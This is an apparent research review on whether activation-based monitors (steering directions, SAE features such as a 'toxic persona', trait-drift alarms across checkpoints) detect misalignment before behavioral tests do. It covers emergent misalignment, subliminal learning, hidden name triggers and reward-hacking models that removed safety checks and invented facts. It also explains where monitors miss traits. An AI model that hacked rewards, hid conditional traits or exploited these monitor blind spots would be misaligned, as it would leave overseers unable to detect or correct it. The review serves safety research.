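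*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models drift from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, found a direct conflict between readout and behavior. A model that denies having preferences in a new chat may, after hours of work, name Python as its favorite language. A judge scored such answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). In Qwen3-32B, real coding sessions lowered the score by an average of 0.47 points compared with meaningless filler of the same length.

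The researchers tried to reverse this drift by steering Qwen3-32B at layer 32 along the "Assistant Axis", a direction published by other researchers, at doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The projection on the axis moved smoothly back towards its usual value, but the judged behavior did not recover. It ended 0.24 points lower, and its correlation with the projection was ρ = −0.80.

If that correlation is a rank correlation with one average per dose, it rests on only four points, and a random ordering would give −0.8 or lower one time in six. The result is therefore good evidence that behavior didn't recover with the projection, but only weak evidence that more steering made it worse. The researchers tested only one layer of one model, and they didn't check fluency at each dose, so damaged text could account for some of the lower scores. Still, anyone monitoring only the projection would have concluded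 that the assistant persona had returned.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, probed and steered Llama 3.1 8B for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. They scaled the steering direction for each behavior so that a dose of 1 moves the average activation without the behavior to the average activation with it. At seven doses from −2 to 2, a judge scored 24 of the model's answers for the behavior and for coherence, each from 1 to 10.

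They also asked the model whether a given transcript showed the behavior, and recorded PD, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The transcript did not show it, and they steered only the transcript's tokens. They report the shift as a share of the normal gap:

shift = (PD steered − PD without behavior) / (PD with behavior − PD without behavior)

A shift of 1 means that steering changed the verdict as much as a transcript with the behavior would have. The measure is an output probability, so it is closer to a behavioral test that uses log-odds than to an internal readout. It also measures the model's verdict on someone else's conduct, not the model's own tendency to behave that way.

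Steering usually changed the verdicts more than the behavior. On real conversations unlike the training examples, a dose of 2 along the high-stakes direction shifted the verdict by 1.34, but the judge's score for behavior rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On examples like the training data, behavior did change with the verdict, and the judge's score rose from 4.08 to 7.54. In role-play tests of deception, the same dose shifted the verdict by 0.35, while the judge's score stayed within 1.3 points of its starting value.

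On the conversations and the role-play tests, behavior never clearly changed at any dose tested. These results therefore don't show an internal change that comes before a behavioral one, and there is no lead to calculate. A monitor that responded this way would have raised a false alarm.

For sycophancy, the two measurements moved in opposite directions. On mathematics questions, a dose of 1 along the difference between the averages shifted the verdict by −0.92, away from sycophancy, while the judge's score for sycophancy rose from about 1 to 9.42. Coherence was 9.21 at a dose of 0.5, 4.17 at 1 and 1.00 at 2. The behavior therefore changed somewhere between 0.5 and 1, where no measurements were taken, and the text was already deteriorating by the time the change appeared. Bajwa and Poesio did not check the judge against human ratings, so some of the apparent sycophancy may come from the judge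 scoring damaged text incorrectly.

### Why measuring the injected direction proves nothing

The problem with measuring the injected direction follows from the definition of a projection. Suppose a researcher adds α units of the direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv/|v|

The readout before steering is s = h·v/|v|. Afterwards it is

s′ = h′·v/|v| = s + α(v·v)/|v|² = s + α

Steering with strength α raises the readout by exactly α, however small α is. The same would happen with a random direction, or in an untrained network that can't write a sentence. Comparing the same text with and without steering even removes the variation between prompts, so the readout appears to detect any amount of steering. The signal-to-noise formula likewise describes how detectable an added vector is, not how detectable a trait is.

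In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a dose of 1 equaled the gap between the drifted projection and the normal one, so for the same text, that dose had to return the projection at layer 32 to normal. The projection's smooth recovery confirms that the steering code worked, but the judged behavior was the only result that could have come out differently.

Yap's deference direction shows how misleading this could be in practice. Adding it at a strength of 2 reduced requests for help from 1.04 to 0.38 per task, which Yap's measure counts as less deference. A projection on the same direction would have reported more. (Requests for help are a narrow measure of deference, so the direction may have affected other parts of the trait as intended.)

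Training doesn't have to move activations along v. If it moves their average by a vector δ, the readout detects only the part that lies along v:

change in readout = |δ| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between δ and v. Steering along v makes θ zero by design. If training moved the average by 10 units at an angle of 80°, the readout would change by only 1.7. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a trait that training stored in an unrelated direction would hardly register. Steering can't reveal what the angle will be.

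### What an independent readout would need

Reading a later layer does not solve the problem, because the residual stream is a running total that still includes the injected vector. For a readout direction w of length 1 at a later layer,

change in readout = α(w·v)/|v| + w·r

where r is everything the later layers do differently because of the injection. The first term is arithmetic, and only the second reflects the model's response. An independent readout would have to subtract the first term or use a w at right angles to v. It should also come from different examples, because directions built from the same ones may share the same accidental features.

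Researchers would need to take the readout before the model writes anything, on prompts that don't mention the trait. Otherwise the readout may be detecting the trait in the text. They would also need to inject random directions of the same length as the trait direction, to see whether the readout responds to any disturbance. Pinto used at least five random directions in each comparison, but measured behavior rather than a readout. To estimate how far the readout leads behavior, researchers would have to test many steering strengths too weak to change behavior, and set the readout and the behavioral test to the same false positive rate.

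None of these studies meets all of those conditions. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which compares steering methods, uses a partly separate readout. Its classifiers score last-layer activations in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini, at a range of steering strengths. But they use activations from the last token of the finished response, after the behavior has already appeared in the text, and some of the injected vector may remain in that layer.

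Bajwa and Poesio had most of what such a test requires. Their sycophancy probe worked best at layer 19, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. They could have recorded the output of a layer-19 probe at each steering dose, after removing the probe's overlap with the injected vectors, but they recorded the model's verdicts instead.

Even that experiment would have measured the readout's sensitivity to steering. Steering pushed every steered token in the same direction, whereas a trait acquired in training may appear only on certain prompts and may involve many small changes across layers. To measure how well a readout detects such a trait, researchers have to train models that acquire it.

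## Fine-tuning with rising amounts of harmful data

Wang and colleagues trained models of this kind from GPT-4o. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that an internal readout can respond at a lower dose of harmful data than a behavioral evaluation. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Another dataset paired programming tasks with secure and insecure code. Fine-tuning on any of the bad datasets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the matching good ones did not. For example, when the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

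### Finding the toxic persona feature

The researchers narrowed the SAE's 2.1 million features down to the ten with the most control over misalignment:

1. They trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, which had not yet been through assistant training, while it processed ordinary text.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation on the evaluation's 44 prompts had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
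3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and looked for those that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way to see whether misalignment fell, and read the texts that activate each feature most.

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect of the ten features. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. It ranked tenth by increase in activation, so only the steering test singled it out.

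The toxic persona feature controls only part of the misbehavior. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce more factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate two sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate an understatement feature. A monitor that tracked only the toxic persona feature could miss a trait that depends mainly on other features.

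The increase in the feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. But those misaligned models were trained entirely on bad data, so this result is little evidence about models trained on data with only a small proportion of bad examples.

### From 300 bad examples to 4,500

In the experiment that mixed good and bad data, each training set had 6,000 examples, so every added bad example replaced a good one. The toxic persona feature had already risen at 5% bad data, or 300 examples. The misalignment score did not rise until there were 1,500 bad examples for subtly wrong health advice and 4,500 for insecure code. The feature therefore rose with a fifth as many bad examples as the score for health advice and a fifteenth as many for code, but these ratios are rough because the true thresholds lie somewhere between the mixtures tested.

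Part of this gap comes from what the evaluation measures. The judge checks for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so it may miss ordinary wrong health advice. A model trained on 300 subtly wrong health answers may well give wrong answers about health, and a simple accuracy test could detect that at a low dose of harmful data. The experiment compares the feature with one test of broad misalignment, and a developer who already distrusted the health data would have run other tests.

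Whether the rise at 5% could serve as an alarm depends on how much the feature varies among models with harmless training. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and mathematics answers. The feature was not very active afterward, even when the training data consisted of vulnerable functions from public code repositories. So neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code as a topic is enough to raise it much.

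The feature also missed a change in the same models. After five to ten training steps on human-written data, GPT-4o began to give incoherent answers, some of which the judge scored as misaligned. When fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent, misalignment was under 1%. Wang and colleagues think this effect is separate from emergent misalignment, which is plausible, but the behavioral test still detected a change in these models that hardly showed in the readout.

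The readout also had an advantage because the search for the feature had relied on models already known to be misaligned and on the evaluation's own prompts. When Wang and colleagues compared activations on the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. A developer could interpret all 100, but the steering test that picks out the important one needs a known misbehavior to measure. The researchers describe their case as a relatively straightforward audit, because a judge could easily detect the behavior and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that the features behind the behavior were likely to stand out.

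### A model that scored zero on the main evaluation

In another result, the toxic persona feature seems to detect a trait before any change in behavior. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheat on automatic tests, for instance by altering the tests or hard-coding the expected results, which is called reward hacking. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. It was less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

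But the model's behavior had already changed in ways that the main evaluation didn't cover. Wang and colleagues found that, more often than the honest model, it claimed to have answers that required tools it lacked, removed safety checks to reach a goal faster, and invented facts about events after its training data ended. The feature therefore did not detect the trait before it changed any behavior. It did respond to a kind of misconduct it had not been selected for, which is useful when nobody knows which evaluation to run.

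Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature increased the sabotage and the invented facts, but not the false claims about tools. The researchers found a different feature for those claims, one that is most active when one character in a conversation deceives another.

### The same experiment on two small Llama models

In 2026 a researcher with a small computing budget ran a similar dose experiment on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training data were medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The readout was simpler than a trait direction. It measured how far the activations at layer 12 pointed away from those of a model trained only on good medical advice, using the cosine distance:

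distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations on the same prompt. A 5% dose produced 28% of the distance at full dose, and a 10% dose produced 45%. On about 400 open-ended questions, judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers only at a dose of 100%.

The reported results don't include a noise floor, the distance between two harmless models. Fine-tuning twice on good advice, with different examples or in a different order, gives two slightly different models, and random differences can only add to a cosine distance. If two such models were typically 25% of the full distance apart, the 28% reading at 5% bad data would be almost all noise. The increase from 28% to 45% suggests that the dose matters. A straight line through those two points reaches 11% at a dose of zero, which hints at a floor well below 28%, but two points are too few to establish one.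 Without a floor, we can't set an alarm threshold, so the experiment doesn't yield a lead.

The distance also doesn't show how the model changed. It would grow whether bad advice made the model more careless, more confident or just briefer. The toxic persona feature is better in this respect, because steering showed what it does.

Better questions narrowed the gap between the doses at which activations and behavior changed. The researcher had the AI model Claude rewrite the test prompts repeatedly, keeping the changes that made bad answers appear at lower doses. With the best set, judges began to flag a meaningful share of answers at 50% bad data instead of 100%. The most useful prompts offered a choice between specific options, raised the stakes, or suggested a safeguard that seemed to make a risky choice acceptable. In the 8B model, an existing set of questions about deception worked even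 better. The measured dose at which behavior first changed therefore depended heavily on the questions, but with the rewritten prompts it was still well above the 5% and 10% doses at which the activations had moved.

### Is it the trait or the training data?

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice teaches a model about medicine and bad advice, and it may also make the model misaligned. A readout could therefore respond to the content of the training data without detecting any tendency to misbehave. There is good evidence for this alternative explanation.

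In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, using text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They averaged the change in the middle layer's activations at each of the first five token positions across 10,000 random web texts. They translated this average into words by inserting it into the model and reading the most likely next tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and risk-related words such as "high". Adding the average change to the activations made models write text resembling their fine-tuning data.

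The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five test questions, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. An internal readout can therefore be far more informative than conversation, but here it mostly revealed the subject of the training data. The activation results alone reliably revealed bad training data or odd behavior in three of the six emergently misaligned models.

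Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. When every training example concerns cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake baking all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average change and replaced it with the original model's. This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

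Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. In models trained on false facts, adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents considerably weakened the trace. With equal numbers of web texts and training documents, the agents on average no longer identified even the general subject. Broad training on varied conversations left little or no trace. Readouts may therefore look more sensitive when tested on narrowly fine-tuned models than they would be in a developer's own training runs, where the data are much more varied.

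The topic alone can't explain the mixture results, though. Wang and colleagues trained some models on good health advice and others on bad health advice, and only the bad advice raised the toxic persona feature. In the Llama experiment, too, all the models compared were medical. The objection could still hold in a narrower form, because the feature might rise when the training answers are the kind an irresponsible character would give, even if the model has not adopted that character. Testing more mixtures of good and bad advice can't settle this, because the bad advice both causes the trait and is the content that the readout may be detecting.

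Two kinds of training data would show whether the toxic persona feature detects the trait or just the harmful data. The first kind contains bad content but doesn't cause the trait. An example is insecure code that the user had asked for, which mostly did not misalign the models in Evans's account. If the feature rose as much on this data as on data that causes the trait, it would be detecting the data. The second kind causes a trait without showing any sign of it.

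### Traits that pass through number sequences

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data that contains no reference to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same base model, on those numbers, and afterwards it named owls as its favorite animal more often. Since the training text never mentions owls, a readout that responds in the student can't be picking them up from the text.

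Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect through the activations. They extracted a direction like a persona vector from the teacher, using the instruction "You love cats" and a neutral one. The cosine between this direction and the student's drift rose steadily during training. It stayed at about 0.1 in students of a teacher with neutral instructions, a harmless comparison of the kind the Llama experiment lacked. The internal change was part of the trait, since steering the original model along the student's drift produced much of the preference, and undoing the drift along the teacher's direction removed more than half of it.

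However, the same drift appeared without a trait. In a second series, Blank and colleagues steered the teachers with vectors, some of them random, instead of instructing them. The students always learned the vector, even when it was random, but their behavior changed only when the vector clearly affected the teacher's ordinary writing. A monitor tracking a vector without that effect would have flagged students whose behavior had not changed.

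Steering can help tell these cases apart. Across 16 animals, the more strongly steering with the teacher's direction changed the original model's stated preferences, the more likely students were to acquire the preference (ρ = 0.75). Steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect, and no student came to prefer them. Steering towards peacocks did change the model's stated preferences, and students came to prefer peacocks after ten passes through the data, though not after two. This is only one animal, but the test on an internal direction correctly predicted a behavior that had not yet appeared.

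#### Love, hate and the same readout

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a model that processes images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained students on number sequences only and then showed them unrelated pictures, such as clouds and landscapes. For a cat student, they took the direction d from the average activation for photos of other animals to the average for photos of cats. The readout is how far the unrelated pictures moved along it:

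shift = (average change in activation)·d/|d|²

A shift of 100% would mean that the clouds had moved as far towards cats as photos of cats are from photos of other animals. For students of teachers that loved one of three animals or three colors, the average shift was 0.81% after 10,000 sequences and 5.44% after 100,000. For students of neutral teachers, it was −0.08%. The shift therefore grew with the amount of training data, and ordinary training on numbers did not cause it.

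The readout failed to distinguish opposite attitudes. The researchers also trained students of teachers that hated owls or the color crimson, and students of teachers that merely thought about them. The images shifted about equally in all three cases. If the readout detected a preference, the students whose teachers hated owls or crimson should have scored differently.

The students' answers sometimes did differ. Students of owl-hating teachers named owls as a favorite in 0% of sampled answers, compared with 9% for students of owl-loving teachers. For crimson, the figures were 3% and 65%. Yet the students of hating teachers were roughly 5 to 40 times as likely to name the hated thing as the original model was (a rise of 1.6 to 3.7 nats in log-probability). Sampling missed this large increase, as the earlier argument about rare answers predicts. Learning the hatred should have made the students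 less likely to name the thing, so the increase suggests that they had mainly learned the topic. With cats, this was clear even in sampled text. Students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%).

The attitude was nevertheless present inside the students. Amjith and colleagues built a second readout from the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and scored 12,688 English words by how strongly those changes pointed towards each. In one version, "disgusting" ranked first for all 19 students of hating teachers, and for none of the 30 students of loving teachers or the 10 neutral ones. The failure to separate love from hate therefore came from the image direction, which the researchers had built from pictures of the topic. A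 sycophancy direction built from texts that discuss flattery could have a similar fault.

These experiments also allow a fairly equal comparison between internal readouts and output probabilities. The task was to pick a student's trait from 30 animals or 30 colors, using only the change from the original model. A projection of the change in activations ranked the right answer first for 23 of 30 students. The change in each answer's probability did so for only 5, because the probability of related words often rose more, such as "hawk" in students of eagle-loving teachers. When students were compared with the other students instead of the original model, the projection ranked the right answer first for 27 and the probability change for 17. Both measures could detect a change, but the internal readout was better at identifying what had changed.

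#### Drift that stays below behavior

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed a trait score in students of Qwen and Llama models. In most of the Llama students, the score rose while behavior stayed close to zero:

| Trait of the Llama teacher | Average change in trait score | Behavior before training | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|---|
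| Prefers owls | +7.77 | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Prefers tigers | +4.68 | 0.37% | 0.78% |
| Prefers whales | +4.32 | 0.47% | 0.61% |
| Prefers dogs | +2.58 | 0.11% | 0.08% |
| Prefers cats | +0.89 | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Malicious | +0.83 | 0.00% | 0.63% |

The increases for whales, dogs and malice were large compared with the variation between runs, but those for cats and tigers were not (the tiger score had a standard deviation of 3.96). Liu and colleagues interpret the results as drift that is present but still below the threshold at which behavior changes.

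However, Liu and colleagues calculate the score from the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed set of answers, not from its activations. An evaluator who can see output probabilities could therefore find the gap between drift and behavior in the table without any access to the model's internals.

A higher score also doesn't always mean more of the trait. Llama students trained on numbers from a malicious Gemma model drifted further than students of a malicious Llama (+1.32 compared with +0.89), but both groups gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. In a separate comparison, changing how the training data was selected slightly raised Gemma's preference for tigers but lowered its tiger score.

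### When more bad data does not mean more of the trait

In some experiments, adding more bad data does not increase the trait, gradually or otherwise. All the dose comparisons so far rely on such an increase, and they work best when it is gradual.

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to correct users' mistakes. They then fine-tuned copies on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences generated by a sycophantic teacher model. At about 250 sequences, sycophancy jumped by more than 50 percentage points to around 94%, and it stayed within about 10 points of that level with more sequences. When behavior changes this abruptly, a readout that responds at half the dose would detect the trait only 125 examples before the behavior changes.

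The threshold may be less sharp than it looks. The two lowest doses were 100 and 250 sequences, so the rise could be gradual between them, or steady in log-odds. The judge was also crude. It was a small model that compares sentences for similarity, so it may fail to distinguish a sycophantic answer from one that merely shares its wording.

Vir and Bhatnagar looked for signs of the change in the model's weights and concluded that it closely resembled harmless fine-tuning. Their figures allow a more hopeful reading. The weights of the corrupted model and of a control trained on neutral numbers each moved a distance of about 40 to 45 from the starting point, and ended about 35 apart. For two changes of equal length a that end a distance c apart, the angle between them follows from

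cos θ = 1 − c²/(2a²)

which gives a cosine of 0.62 to 0.70, or an angle of roughly 50°. A monitor that measured only the size of the change would see almost no difference between the two models. One that knew which direction to check might have a good deal to work with, but the experiment did not follow a sycophancy direction across the doses.

Diluting the data that carries a trait with harmless data can even strengthen the trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a teacher model that always answers in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for a user named Michael. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 harmless sequences written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 sequences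 did not have this effect.

They also varied the share of sequences from the German-speaking teacher while keeping the total at 30,000. At 0%, the model gave no German answers. At 30%, it gave German answers to 58.7% of prompts mentioning Michael, and at 100% it again gave none.

A harmful trait showed a similar but smaller effect. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the passing-grade instruction but didn't change under the normal one.

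Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, which a small invented example can illustrate. Let the number task have a signal strength of 3 and the name Michael a strength of 1, and let the model learn a weight for each, preferring small weights. The German-speaking teacher's examples always contain both, and require

3·w(task) + 1·w(Michael) = 1

The smallest weights that satisfy this are w(task) = 0.3 and w(Michael) = 0.1, so in a conversation with Michael that has nothing to do with numbers, the trait's strength is only 0.1. Harmless examples contain the task without the name, which adds the requirement 3·w(task) = 0. The trait must then depend on the name alone, so w(Michael) has to be 1, and the trait has strength 1 in any conversation with Michael.

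The effect requires a feature that appears in the bad examples but not in the harmless ones. In the German experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name. It also depends on scale, since a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German habit in one run from 100,000 of the teacher's sequences without any harmless data. Wang and colleagues' mixtures had no deliberate marker, and their misalignment scores rose with the share of bad data, so their result holds. But bad data from a single careless source could easily contain an unintended marker.

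This makes the share of bad data an unreliable scale for studying readouts. A readout that rose steadily from 0% to 100% bad data would look reliable on a graph, but in the German experiment it would be highest at 100%, where the model never speaks German. Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting the readout against the trait's measured strength, on prompts with and without the suspected marker. A monitor that uses only neutral prompts may miss a conditional trait, as an ordinary evaluation does, because those prompts lack the marker.

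## Checkpoints followed through a training run

Wang and colleagues measured separately trained models at the end of their training, so their dose experiment can't show whether an internal readout changes before behavior does. Nghiem and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, followed 36 fine-tuning runs from checkpoint to checkpoint. Their monitor distinguished safe checkpoints from dangerous ones very accurately, but it seldom did so early.

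### Seven trait directions, measured every ten steps

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. Each run went through 1,000 examples twice, at about 16 examples per step, and produced 13 checkpoints. The researchers repeated every run three times with different samples of the data.

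The seven traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The researchers extracted the directions once per model, before fine-tuning. For each trait, they used five instructions that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, each paired with 30 questions. They chose the layer by steering along the directions at several layers and looking for a strong effect on the answers that didn't make them incoherent.

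At each checkpoint, the researchers measure drift along the seven directions on the 115 neutral prompts. A statistical model then converts the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers mostly report results for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They fitted one for each language model, using training runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics and a mostly harmless dataset with some answers to harmful requests. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

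They then tested the monitors on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences never made these models misaligned, so 12 of the 36 test runs stayed harmless. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitors missed four of them (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. Simpler signals did worse:

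| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector flagged nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. With other regressors, its false positive rate fell to 8.4%, but it missed about 15% of the dangerous checkpoints. Some of its false alarms may have been early warnings, because 95 of the safe checkpoints came from runs that were dangerous at another point. The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because this one had 256 features and the one for GPT-4o had 2.1 million.

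The choice of directions mattered. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. But the monitor's own seven directions are best understood as a combined measure of general misalignment, not as separate measures of each trait. Removing sycophancy from the profile made little difference in any of the four models, and the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. A model that only became more sycophantic might therefore not trigger the alarm.

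### Accurate but rarely early

In the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came early in four, on time in 16 and late in four, and the average lead was only 0.4 steps, or about six training examples. The monitor could still reach 98% accuracy because most checkpoints fall well before or well after the change in behavior, where they are easy to classify. A monitor that was one checkpoint late in every run would still have caught 89% of the dangerous checkpoints.

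The errors mostly clustered by model and dataset. The early alarms came in all three Llama runs on financial advice, by one checkpoint each, and in one Qwen run, by two. The late alarms came in all three Gemma runs on wrong professional advice and in another Qwen run. So the lead seems to depend on whether the regressor overestimates or underestimates misalignment for a given model and dataset, which a developer starting a new run wouldn't know in advance.

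All five false positives were early alarms in runs that later became dangerous. The monitor never raised an alarm in the 12 harmless runs, but all 12 used the same number-sequence dataset.

### Why the alarm coincides with the behavior

The way Nghiem and colleagues fitted the regressor largely explains the timing. They trained it to predict the misalignment rate at each checkpoint from the drift at that same checkpoint. Suppose drift at four successive checkpoints is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the misalignment rate is 0%, 0%, 2% and 8%. The activations start to change at the first checkpoint, but the regressor learns to predict a rate of 0% at a drift of 2. It will raise an alarm only when drift is between 3 and 4, which is when the misalignment rate crosses 6%.

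The researchers could have forecast the rate by fitting the regressor to its value two checkpoints later. A drift of 2 would then predict a rate of 8%. This warning would be useful only if harmless runs seldom reach a drift of 2, so the possible lead time depends on how early harmful drift can be distinguished from harmless drift.

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what the experiment can show. If the alarm and the behavior both cross their thresholds between steps 30 and 40, the recorded lead is zero, even if one crossed at step 31 and the other at step 39. A constant lead of five steps would appear as a ten-step lead in about half the runs and as zero in the others, but never as a late alarm. The four late alarms therefore rule out a constant lead, though some models and datasets could still have leads of a few steps. There was also little room for a long lead, because dangerous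 runs had about nine dangerous checkpoints out of 13, which left about four at which an alarm could have come early.

The start of misaligned behavior was also hard to date precisely. The evaluation had 72 questions, with one sampled answer to each. If the judge could score every answer, five misaligned ones put a checkpoint over the 6% line. A model with a true rate of 4% would give five or more about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would give four or fewer about 31% of the time. The researchers dated the start of misalignment to the first checkpoint over the line, and a run has several opportunities to cross it by chance. This probably makes the date slightly too early and so understates the monitor's lead.

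*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of reward hacking using 12 pairs of thresholds. Each pair sets one threshold for the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and another for how common the shortcut is among high-scoring answers. The paper reports the whole interval from the earliest date to the latest, which is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. If a readout's lead is shorter than that interval, the choice of thresholds could create or remove the lead.

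A longer lead may be possible, because models often learn a harmful task well before they become broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed four model families through fine-tuning on insecure code, with a checkpoint every five steps. On average, 93% of the improvement at writing insecure code came before misalignment appeared. But a readout that crossed its threshold during this period could be detecting only the insecure code, not a tendency to misbehave elsewhere.

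The same experiment suggests that a developer does not always need to detect a trait before it changes behavior. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, the researchers could avoid it by going back to an earlier checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the coding skill. They found these checkpoints with behavioral tests alone. If a developer has saved its checkpoints and nobody has used the model yet, detecting the trait one checkpoint late means losing a few steps of training.

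### Drift under harmless fine-tuning

Harmless training can move activations nearly as far as harmful training does. Nghiem and colleagues measured this using a dataset in which people describe reckless behavior in extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious version of each answer, then trained each model on either the reckless or the safe answers. Both sets used the same prompts, so only the content of the answers could explain a difference.

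Training on reckless answers led to final misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with 0% to 0.5% for safe answers. But the safe answers still caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen. The regressor distinguished the two fairly well because it uses the whole profile. For Llama, it predicted a misalignment rate of 3.4% after safe training and 16.3% after reckless training. Across all checkpoints, the monitors missed six of the 96 dangerous ones and flagged two of the 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

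In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the trait scores by different amounts but in almost the same direction, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. This may be because any narrow fine-tuning weakens some of the model's earlier training as an assistant. An alarm set to respond to smaller movements in this direction, so that it warns earlier, will also flag more harmless runs.

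Drift also grows with longer training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions for 626 steps, about five times as long as in the main experiment. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on distance along the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Averaging over more prompts would not remove this drift.

Adding the number of training steps to the alarm's inputs and a long harmless run to its calibration data solved most of the problem. The new alarm, which used one direction of drift, flagged no harmless checkpoints in three of the models and 2.8% in Gemma. It missed no dangerous checkpoints in an equally long run on risky financial advice. A similar alarm that used all seven trait scores did worse, flagging 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

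### New training methods, models and starting points

The monitor's accuracy depends on calibration runs that resemble the new run. When Nghiem and colleagues changed the conditions, it often failed by staying silent:

| New condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights instead of an adapter | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, with calibration from the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
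| Qwen 2.5 14B, with calibration from the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, with its own calibration | 16.4% | 0% |
| A model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |
| Almost no dangerous examples in calibration, for three of four models | 68.0% | 0% |

In full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, most of the change in activations happened within ten steps, compared with about 60 for an adapter. The change was nearly over by the first checkpoint after training began, so no monitor with this checkpoint spacing could have given useful warning. The readout still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the 6% threshold was too high. Lowering it to 3.5% cut the miss rate to 8.9%, but the researchers could find that threshold only because they already knew which checkpoints were dangerous.

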